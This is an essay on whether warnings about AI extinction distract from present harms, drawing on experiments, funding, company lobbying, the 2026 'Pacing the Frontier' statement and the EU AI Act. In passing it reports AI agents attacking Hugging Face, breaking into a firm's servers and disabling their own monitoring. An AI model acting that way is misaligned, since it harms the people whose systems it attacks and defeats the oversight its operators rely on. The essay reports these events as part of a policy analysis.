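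Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that participants would react to the content and not to the writing. In February they asked participants how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They then realised that this question mixed up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

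| What participants rated | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | February | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| | June | +0.07 | No |
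| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | May | −0.42 | Just short |
| | June | +0.11 | No |

Hoes and Gilardi also report figures corrected for the number of tests because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 69 tests would be expected to produce three or four positive results even if headlines had no effect.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't make people think it was less capable of causing ordinary harm, and in February they made people think it was more so. In the June experiment, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

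The question about impact gives the critics some support. It comes closest to what they fear, because someone who has just read about the end of humanity may find a biased hiring program less significant by comparison. Roughly that happened in May, when ratings fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The June experiment didn't reproduce the fall, but a calculation from the published statistics shows that its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The experiments also differed in design. Half of May's participants were British, and each May participant rated only one statement of each kind. Either difference could have affected the results.

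It's unclear how much we can conclude from the impact ratings. Participants in June rated the impact of existential outcomes about as high as that of immediate harms. This is strange if they took the question literally, and it suggests that many of them did not picture extinction very concretely.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more cautious claim than their title. Hoes was also cautious when the University of Zurich announced the results, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Some opponents of the distraction claim have gone further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, takes the experiments to show that the claim "simply is not true", and recommends assuming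 that claims of this kind are false.

That goes too far, because a participant can rate both extinction and job losses a nine, while an editor with one front page has to choose. The experiments also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, not of reading such headlines for years. And the control group read nothing, whereas an extinction story in a real newspaper takes the place of another story. A reader who would otherwise have learned about the Dutch benefits scandal never learns of it, and this loss wouldn't show up as reduced concern in a comparison with people who read nothing. The experiments are good evidence that extinction headlines don't make readers less concerned about ordinary harms, but they can't show what editors leave out or what a ministry has no time to do.

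Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. People avoid thinking about their own death, find it hard to imagine exponential growth, and can't connect extinction stories with their own lives. If so, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms, and critics have less reason to think that talk of extinction draws attention away from everything else.

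### News coverage

Swoboda and colleagues rely mainly on Grunewald for evidence about attention outside the laboratory. In late 2023 he collected five kinds: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of well-known critics, grants, and a parallel with environmentalism. He works in AI governance, closer to the people who worry about extinction, and he considered each kind of evidence weak on its own.

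Searches and follower counts give a rough idea of what coverage made people curious about, though none of the five measures counts news stories. Interest in extinction by AI jumped in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter. Searches for critics such as Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, for organisations that work on present harms, and for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" stayed as high as before or rose.

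Since interest in AI was rising generally at the time, Grunewald also used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI as a whole. For most topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, and with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. These shifts are modest, since a rise of 0.3 would take an average week to about the 62nd percentile. The model also assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which he admits is unrealistic. A scandal at an AI company, for instance, could have led people to search for both.

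The critics' Twitter followings grew at least as fast during the surge as before it, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan gained followers in sudden jumps around that time. This isn't very surprising, since journalists who write about extinction usually want a sceptic to quote. In September 2026, Dignum also gained an audience for harms she thought the extinction story was hiding, when she answered journalists' questions about an AI armageddon with an essay that brought up the Dutch scandal, Robodebt and the Post Office.

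She could fairly say that she would rather have had the calls about Robodebt. Attention to critics is also a poor measure of attention to victims, because a critic may spend an interview explaining why AI won't kill everyone instead of discussing debt notices. A better test would compare the number of stories about, say, welfare algorithms in weeks when extinction dominated the news with the number in similar weeks when it didn't. The week Jacob Coxon resigned would be an obvious place to start.

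### Money and talent

Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed to AI safety. They took the figure from an overview published in 2023, so much of the money must have been given before that year's headlines about extinction. The figure shows that AI safety is well funded, but not that the money came from work on present harms. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which is best known for recommending cheap ways to save lives in poor countries. If it had never taken an interest in AI, it would more likely have spent the money on malaria nets than on audits of welfare software.

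The organisations that work on present harms didn't lose their funders. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and two similar groups, some of them well after the spring surge. That November ten American philanthropies announced they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying by when. Grunewald points out that grants take months to arrange and that funders' priorities may take longer to change. His figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a gradual decline.

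The $336 million is 1.3 percent of the $25.2 billion that went into generative AI, and the $200 million is 0.8 percent. These percentages overstate the two fields' share, because the $25.2 billion is for one year and the smaller sums cover more than one. If bias researchers and alignment researchers are short of money, competition between them is not the main reason.

The argument that concern about extinction displaces work on present harms looks stronger where one budget pays for both. Loi and colleagues mention the Alignment Project, through which Britain's AI Security Institute and partners from several governments, companies and charities fund research on keeping AI systems under control. A government could have spent its share on inspectors for automated welfare decisions instead, but it could also have spent the money on something unrelated to AI, such as roads.

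Researchers' time is harder to divide than money, because a doctoral student writes only one thesis. *Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 *Washington Post* article on how elite universities like Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse", in which critics complained of an obsession with one kind of catastrophe. Some talented students who now work on alignment would surely have studied fairness or privacy otherwise, and some would have gone into banking. The obsession doesn't seem to have spread far beyond such universities. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, few AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry.

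Loi and colleagues also give an example of talent reaching politics. In 2022 Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed Max Katz in the office of US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people who worry about extinction had access to Congress. It would be evidence of distraction only if Heinrich's office then neglected present harms, which Loi and colleagues don't show.

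Some research also serves both sides, as the Umeå critique of RLHF showed by drawing on alignment researchers' own catalogue of faults.

### Legislation

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords did not rule out a catastrophe, but called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyber attacks and child abuse material.

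Grunewald's evidence on policy is mixed. President Biden's order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of extinction headlines, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. During those months, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms. Grunewald finds that reasonable for an international meeting, just as a climate summit may leave littering to local councils. He still counts the summit as some evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

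A few proposals now address only extreme risk. The day before Coxon resigned, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, according to UnHerd (2026). A bill on one subject is weak evidence of a parliament's priorities, though. The EU's AI Act is a better test because it covers both extreme risk and present harms.

### What makes something a distraction

Olle Häggström replies to Dignum's school that the charge of distraction is sound only if the existential risk is negligible, so the critics have to show that it is negligible before they can complain about the attention it gets. Similarly, a fire alarm takes hospital staff away from their patients, but people would call it a distraction only if there were no fire. Grunewald reached the same conclusion, and remarked that the argument about distraction was itself distracting people from the question of how big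 the risks are.

Häggström is mostly right, but "only if" is a little too strong. Attention to a risk is worth having when it leads someone to do something useful. Even if the risk of extinction were 5 percent, another article about it that changed nobody's plans would take up space for no benefit. A critic can therefore object to a particular article without first proving that the risk is tiny. Objecting to serious work on reducing the risk would still require that proof.

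Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who now works on AI safety, holds that present harms and extreme risks both need work. Loi and colleagues doubt that this can work in practice. They argue that under longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate decisions made today, even a 1 percent chance of losing everyone who might ever live outweighs any present harm. They also object that such calculations cannot accommodate rights that hold however much is at stake. They conclude that longtermists "cannot recognize present harms as comparably important" without giving up their method.

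This is a good objection to that method, but most of the people in this dispute don't need the method. Evan Hubinger's estimate covered only the next decade, and Jacob Tsimerman's calculation counted only people who are alive now, so neither relies on claims about the far future. Counting only present people doesn't always favour work on extinction, either. If the risk is very small, a cheap reform that stops a welfare office from impoverishing thousands of families can easily be a better use of the money.

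People who discuss "present harms" can also choose whose harms to consider without saying so. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither side of the debate has a good account of what AI may do to the global South. It mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before large language models. In its view, people in rich countries who call extinction the most important risk are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". A list of present harms drawn up in Brussels or Berlin could also overlook that suffering, so reducing news coverage of extinction would not by itself bring attention to Kenya.

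### Harms that add up

Hoes and Gilardi cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh as a reason not to treat the two kinds of risk as exclusive. Kasirzadeh has tried to connect them by distinguishing decisive existential risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the familiar scenario in which a very capable system causes the catastrophe in a single overwhelming event. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms that are each survivable but together weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have withstood.

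Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, although they offer it as a criticism of longtermists. They argue that human rights violations erode democracy, that a weakened democracy can't coordinate, and that a society that can't coordinate can't deal with existential threats. The Dutch benefits scandal might be an early link in this chain, since people the state wrongly accused of fraud have less reason to trust it in an emergency. Swoboda and colleagues also discuss sceptics who expect AI to cause a slow disaster without superintelligence, by making existing problems worse.

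If this is right, working on present harms is one way of working on existential risk, and the two compete much less than they seem to. Dignum's school would also have a reason to care about existential risk, since its own casework would provide the data.

Harms don't automatically add up to a catastrophe, because societies also repair damage, and most scandals end in compensation, new rules or a change of government. To show that an accumulative catastrophe is likely, someone would have to show that AI causes damage faster than institutions can repair it, and that damage in one area weakens the next. Loi and colleagues describe a chain with four links. If each link after the first followed from the previous one half the time, the first would lead to the last one time in eight, but nobody knows whether half is anywhere near right. They call the chain about as plausible a route to collapse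 as misaligned AI, which is the kind of estimate they criticise longtermists for making. They acknowledge that their suspicion of bias against such chains needs empirical research.

The idea also doesn't cover everything that alignment researchers fear. A country with honest officials, fair algorithms and high trust in government would respond better to an AI system that had escaped control, but these things alone would not prevent the escape.

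### Policies both sides can support

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an early reply to the one-sentence statement on extinction, was sceptical of the statement but proposed institutions that would reduce the risks AI already poses and prepare society for risks discovered later. It also wanted more influence for people who had long warned about AI's effects on society without getting much attention. It asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supports building such powerful systems, which people in either camp could ask. Loi and colleagues similarly want today's decisions to leave behind institutions that can face "whatever future arrives".

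The two sides already support many of the same measures, as the pause letter's requests for audits and liability showed, but they agree less about what those measures are for. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including several chief executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort. Dignum responded in *Thinking in Public* with a post titled "Pacing is not direction". Slower development may reassure someone who fears losing control of AI, but it doesn't settle what the technology is for or who decides.

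Shared policies also leave some choices. Suppose a regulator has 20 inspectors. A rule that companies must report serious incidents and a power to demand their records help all 20, whether an agent has broken into another firm's servers or a benefits program has cut off hundreds of families. But if the regulator sends five inspectors to study how well a new model can hack, those five can't visit welfare offices that month. The regulator might reasonably send none, five or fifteen, depending on how dangerous it thinks the model is and how many families are waiting. Because the two kinds of work compete for the same staff, both sides have reason to ask for more inspectors.

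## Whether extinction warnings serve AI companies

In 2026, several leaders of AI companies asked governments to supervise them more closely, even though their companies would have to answer to more inspectors. Critics suspect that these requests, and the extinction warnings that accompany them, do the companies more good than harm.

### How a warning could pay

In full, the suspicion has five steps.

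1. A company warns that its product may one day escape human control.
2. The warning makes the product look extraordinarily powerful, which attracts customers and investors.
3. Politicians turn for advice to the people who understand the product, most of whom work for the company or its rivals.
4. Those advisers steer lawmakers towards rules that suit large companies, such as voluntary promises, rules about future systems, or requirements that small competitors can't afford to meet.
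5. The company adds that somebody will build the technology anyway, so the public can influence who builds it but not whether it exists.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes AlgorithmWatch's fullest case that extinction warnings bring AI companies influence and milder rules. In December 1953, American cigarette executives decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have a new strategy of talking about future threats, which makes documented harms look small and makes the companies seem like the only ones able to control what they have built.

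His best evidence is a speech that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave in September 2023. She repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Earlier documents on AI risk, from the US government in 2016 and the Commission in 2021, don't mention the collapse of society. By the time of the speech, both the warning and the companies' preferred remedy had clearly reached the top of European politics.

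Kayser-Bril adds that von der Leyen pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later. But the Commission's main proposal to loosen the Act dates from November 2025, more than two years after the speech, so it could have had many other causes. He also points out that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 paused. However, *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign that letter. Kayser-Bril acknowledges that he is guessing at motives. He writes that "perhaps" the pause had another purpose, and he thinks executives probably just noticed that the story worked.

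There is less evidence for the claim about investors. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They write that powerful companies promote the idea of human-level AI "to bolster the value of their companies", but they give no figures for any company's value. Only one of the 81 papers explicitly dealt with the interests of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues reasonably call that a failing of the literature, but it also means the literature can't support their claim.

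Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, test the extinction argument using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that anyone who seriously asserts something claims that it is true, that they mean it, and that it is right to say it. They find the argument faulty on all three counts. They warn that it could turn AI development into "a strategic game driven by economic interests of the few", though they do not claim to have observed this.

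Virginia Dignum focuses on the claim that AI is inevitable. In her Carnegie Council interview, she said that a very small group of people chooses how to build AI, and that AI is "much less inevitable than what they are trying to make us believe". She also described a film clip in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he tells investors that a powerful AI will work out how to earn them a return. The clip is good evidence that executives raise money with extravagant promises, but it contains no extinction warning.

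Promises and warnings about AI can describe the same abilities, though. Quartz counted the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times in an earlier warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and called the essay "a positioning statement". Amodei had used the same phrase in 2024 to describe AI's benefits. The abilities that would make an AI system dangerous are largely the ones that customers pay for, whereas a reactor that might melt down doesn't produce more electricity. This difference may explain why, as Kayser-Bril observes, the nuclear industry never advertised its own catastrophes.

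### The pacing statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

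OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement and gave up nothing by doing so. Stan reports that the signatories did not ask anybody to slow down now. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, did want companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

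Dignum's reply, "Pacing is not direction", came three days later. In her podcast interview, she prioritized the questions of who benefits from the technology and who has access to it, which she wants international agencies to address. If Washington did everything the signatories asked, the same small group would still decide what to build, but more slowly.

### What Anthropic promised

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, the same day as Dignum's essay on extinction headlines. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Under his three-step plan, each leading company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments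 would then negotiate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside every leading company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace overall. He also announced voluntary steps by Anthropic. The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much delay some of these measures would cause.

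| Measure | Who is bound | Who would check | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| International tools for slowing AI | Nobody | Nobody yet | No estimate |
| Evaluators with roughly an employee's access | Anthropic, which has begun | Outside groups such as METR | No estimate |
| A 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic, as an experiment | The evaluators | About 2 weeks, if the company keeps it up |
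| A six-week delay to one large training run | Anthropic | The evaluators | 2–3 days |
| A wait of 60–90 days for every leading company | Nobody, unless Congress passes a law | A government agency | About 2 months |

The estimates for the two waiting periods concern when AI will fully automate AI research, and the estimate for the training run concerns the arrival of dangerous abilities. All are uncertain.

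Anthropic's most substantial promise is to give invited evaluators access to its training process. The company already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Brittney Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei concedes "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators with this access can find out what the company omitted. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a public authority that can punish the bank, while invited evaluators can only report what they find. Amodei says he hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time, but until a law requires them, the company can drop them.

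The plan also suits a company that is ahead, because if every company slowed equally, the leader would stay in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He admits that some of the agreements he wants between companies are legally difficult, presumably because competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

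Other parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. Amodei wants the government to be able to block his company's models. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued for harm. A company that wanted a law mainly to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points.

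Amodei takes both sides on inevitability. He writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and Dignum could agree with that. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Here a chief executive is stating the fifth step of the suspicion himself. However, someone can accept the warning and reject this claim. Lifland, who takes the danger at least as seriously, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

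### Warnings from people outside the companies

Lifland's criticism counts against the view that extinction warnings are advertising. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, not a year or two. Mowshowitz, another writer who fears extinction, calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". If governments followed the two writers' advice, AI companies would lose a large part of their business.

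The warnings are also older than the companies. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good wrote about losing control of machines decades before OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The fear helped to create the companies. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI the next year, and Dario Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Executives are therefore unlikely to have invented the danger to sell products, although their companies can still profit from the warnings.

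Some of the people who give these warnings don't sell AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the 2023 pause letter. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* called recent misbehaviour by AI agents a "warning shot". The Commission also didn't have to rely on executives for expertise. Bareis and colleagues mention that in 2024 it chose Bengio, a university professor, to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

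The open letters of 2023 give the critics a better argument. Apart from Musk, the leaders of AI companies did not sign the March letter, which asked them to stop training more powerful systems. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did sign the May statement, which warned of extinction but asked for no restrictions.

People inside the industry insist that they mean what they say, but sincere employees can work for a company with incentives to rush. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, says that he signed the statement because he agrees with it, and that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. *We Should Slow Down*, a blog post supporting the signatories, raises one of the critics' worries, that the two leading companies will rush because they have debts to pay and valuations to justify.

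Mathias Biilmann (2026), in *Natural pacing through human accountability*, shows that Dignum's view of responsibility doesn't depend on the warnings being made in bad faith. Biilmann, whose company Netlify hosts websites, thinks it would be "disingenuous" to dismiss the fears as a ploy. He objects that people describe a machine doing the damage, when they should say that a particular company's research team might take down the internet. He adds that if Netlify employees attacked a competitor, he could hardly blame the company's servers.

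### Lobbying and lawsuits

Competition, rather than insincerity, could explain why a company warns of disaster and keeps building. Max Tegmark, who organised the pause letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, in which all the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, but one that slows down alone falls behind. Competition is only a partial excuse, since Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development after the attack on Hugging Face.

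A law that bound every company would remove the excuse that slowing down means falling behind. Companies' responses to such laws are therefore a better test of sincerity than whether they slow down alone, and their record is mixed. California's SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety testing and made large developers liable. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the companies issuing the warnings and spared most of their small rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened it, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

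In June 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement, *Time* reported that the company had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of the AI Act. In the United States, AI companies and their executives now fund both sides of the debate over regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that favours safeguards.

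Anthropic's positions can also coincide with its commercial interests. Willison describes a dispute in July 2026 over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic warned that people could misuse AI for cyber or biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's product whether or not it made anyone safer. But the company also said it had "never advocated for a ban" on open-weight models, and a ban would have protected its product more.

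Opponents can also use a company's own statements about danger against it in court. California's lawsuit over the July break-in cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had been able to disable monitoring. Public warnings of disaster make it harder for an executive to argue that nobody saw the danger.

### How far a motive discredits a warning

A clear financial motive would make a warning weaker evidence, but it wouldn't show that the warning is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company's future products will be dangerous. If warnings make the company money, its chief executive might give one 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 60 percent of the time when it isn't. Hearing the warning should then raise the listener's estimate only to about 14 percent. If warnings lose the company money, the executive might give one 50 percent of the time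 when the danger is real and 5 percent of the time when it isn't, and the estimate should rise to about 53 percent.

It does not fall below 10 percent in either case. If a critic proved that every executive was advertising, that would show that people should ignore what executives say. The critic would still have to address the records of the July break-in and the arguments of people with nothing to sell.

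The critics can document some of their account. Company leaders issued the warnings, von der Leyen repeated one while praising voluntary rules, OpenAI opposed binding laws, and Amodei tells readers that a pause is infeasible. Nobody has shown that the warnings raised a company's value, that they caused lawmakers to choose milder rules, or that executives gave them for either purpose. SB 1047 suggests that the warnings sometimes lead lawmakers to propose stricter rules.

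Historians can describe the cigarette companies' strategy in detail largely because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal documents. If California's case against OpenAI gets far enough, it may produce similar records of what executives expected their warnings to achieve.

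## How European law treats present harms and extreme risks

The European Union has rules on both unfair welfare software and AI that people can't control, mostly in a single statute, so it is a good place to test the distraction argument. Bareis and colleagues argue that stories of catastrophic AI are already turning into policy decisions and creating "political lock-in effects". If they are right that this comes at the expense of addressing present harms, European rules for ordinary AI systems should have been weakened or delayed as concern about extreme risks grew.

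### The dispute in the expert group

Virginia Dignum took part in this dispute early on, as a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up in June 2018. The group's 52 members also included Luciano Floridi and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019) noted his membership.

The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, released for consultation in December 2018, had a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns". It gave three examples: machines that have conscious experience, machines that reach and act on their own moral judgments, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The draft called such concerns speculative and said their probability might be very low. But because the harm could be very high, it recommended keeping them in mind and spending money to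 reduce the uncertainty. A footnote warned that a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them". The draft also said that the subsection had been "highly controversial" and that the group's members had not agreed on it.

One of the three examples should have appealed to Dignum, because it was close to her own view. The draft objected to artificial moral agents because they could make it harder to keep responsibility with humans.

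Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that no other point caused as much discussion, and that members argued about general AI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether these two counted as risks.

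*No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta, is based on interviews with the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and other members of the group. Klöver and Fanta report that Metzinger had helped to write the warnings, and that Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave if the warnings stayed. They don't give Dignum's reasons, and Smuha describes the quarrel without naming anyone.

Dignum's side largely won. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out seven requirements, including human oversight, non-discrimination and accountability, but none on long-term risk. The final text did keep a short paragraph recommending regular assessment of long-term concerns, and a footnote in which some members call superintelligence and artificial consciousness possible long-term risks and many others call them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta say that only the footnote survived,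 which slightly overstates the loss.

Metzinger mostly blamed business for the guidelines' faults, and called them "strongly industry-dominated" in *AI at the service of society* (2019), his slides for an event at the European Parliament. That doesn't explain this dispute very well, because the two members who reportedly threatened to leave were academics, and Smuha says that opinions on general AI often didn't follow the lines between industry, universities and campaign groups. Metzinger later spread the blame more widely, writing in *Applied ethics* (2025) that "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" had dismissed artificial consciousness in 2019.

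He also agreed with Dignum about responsibility. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he complained that the guidelines ignored long-term risks, but also called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on passages the group left out, expressed the same disappointment in a blog post (Häggström, 2019).

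In 2019, people who cared about present harms pushed extreme risks out of a set of European guidelines, though the guidelines were not binding.

### Duties on providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, binds companies and public bodies and puts much of the responsibility view into law. It gives duties to the providers and deployers of AI systems, and none to the systems themselves. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

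The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. An annex lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring, and deciding who receives public benefits or must repay them. A system like the Dutch risk model would almost certainly be covered today.

| Duty | Who has it | What it would have required in the Dutch case |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks and examine the data for bias (Articles 9 and 10) | Provider | Questioning the use of nationality before the model ran |
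| Let users interpret the output (Article 13) | Provider | Giving officials more than a bare score |
| Have trained people oversee the system, with the authority to do so (Article 26) | Deployer | Officials who could recognise a bad score and overrule it |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use (Article 27) | Public bodies and some companies | The assessment that the tax authorities never made |
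| Explain the system's role in a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | An answer for parents who asked what they had done wrong |

These duties apply whether or not a machine understands anything or has a will. They also address several of the responsibility gaps that the Dutch case illustrates, because they require specific organisations to look for problems beforehand and explain themselves afterwards.

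The Act would still not have addressed much of the scandal. It doesn't govern the harsh benefits law or the €3,000 threshold that turned small debts into accusations of gross negligence. Its preamble also says that the definition of AI should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Australia's Robodebt formula and the British Post Office's accounting software, two of Dignum's three main examples, would therefore probably fall outside the Act even if an EU country used them today. The fixed rules that led the Dutch student finance agency to discriminate would probably fall outside it too. Protection therefore depends on how the software works inside, which is odd from the viewpoint of a school of thought that looks at the whole sociotechnical system. Each member state also decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

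### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use. A model that can write poems, screen job applicants and break into computers is hard to classify this way. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk.

Article 3 defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

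Since nobody can measure this directly, Article 51 uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums that computers do. As a rough guide, training takes six operations for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore need

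6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the line. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

Under Article 55, the provider of such a model has to:

- evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
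- record and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The preamble's list of possible systemic risks includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves, as well as harmful bias and discrimination. The concern about extreme risks, which the expert group had reduced to a footnote in 2019, therefore entered European law in 2024 alongside the harms that Dignum's school cares about most.

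Lawmakers did not weaken the other chapters to add this one. In June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the European Parliament voted to add the fundamental rights assessment that became Article 27, along with more bans on intrusive uses of AI. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank that opposes building policy around distant risks, was relieved that alarmism had apparently not swayed EU regulators. If talk of extinction had displaced attention to present harms, it should have done so in those months, when it was loudest and lawmakers could still change the text.

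### The Code of Practice

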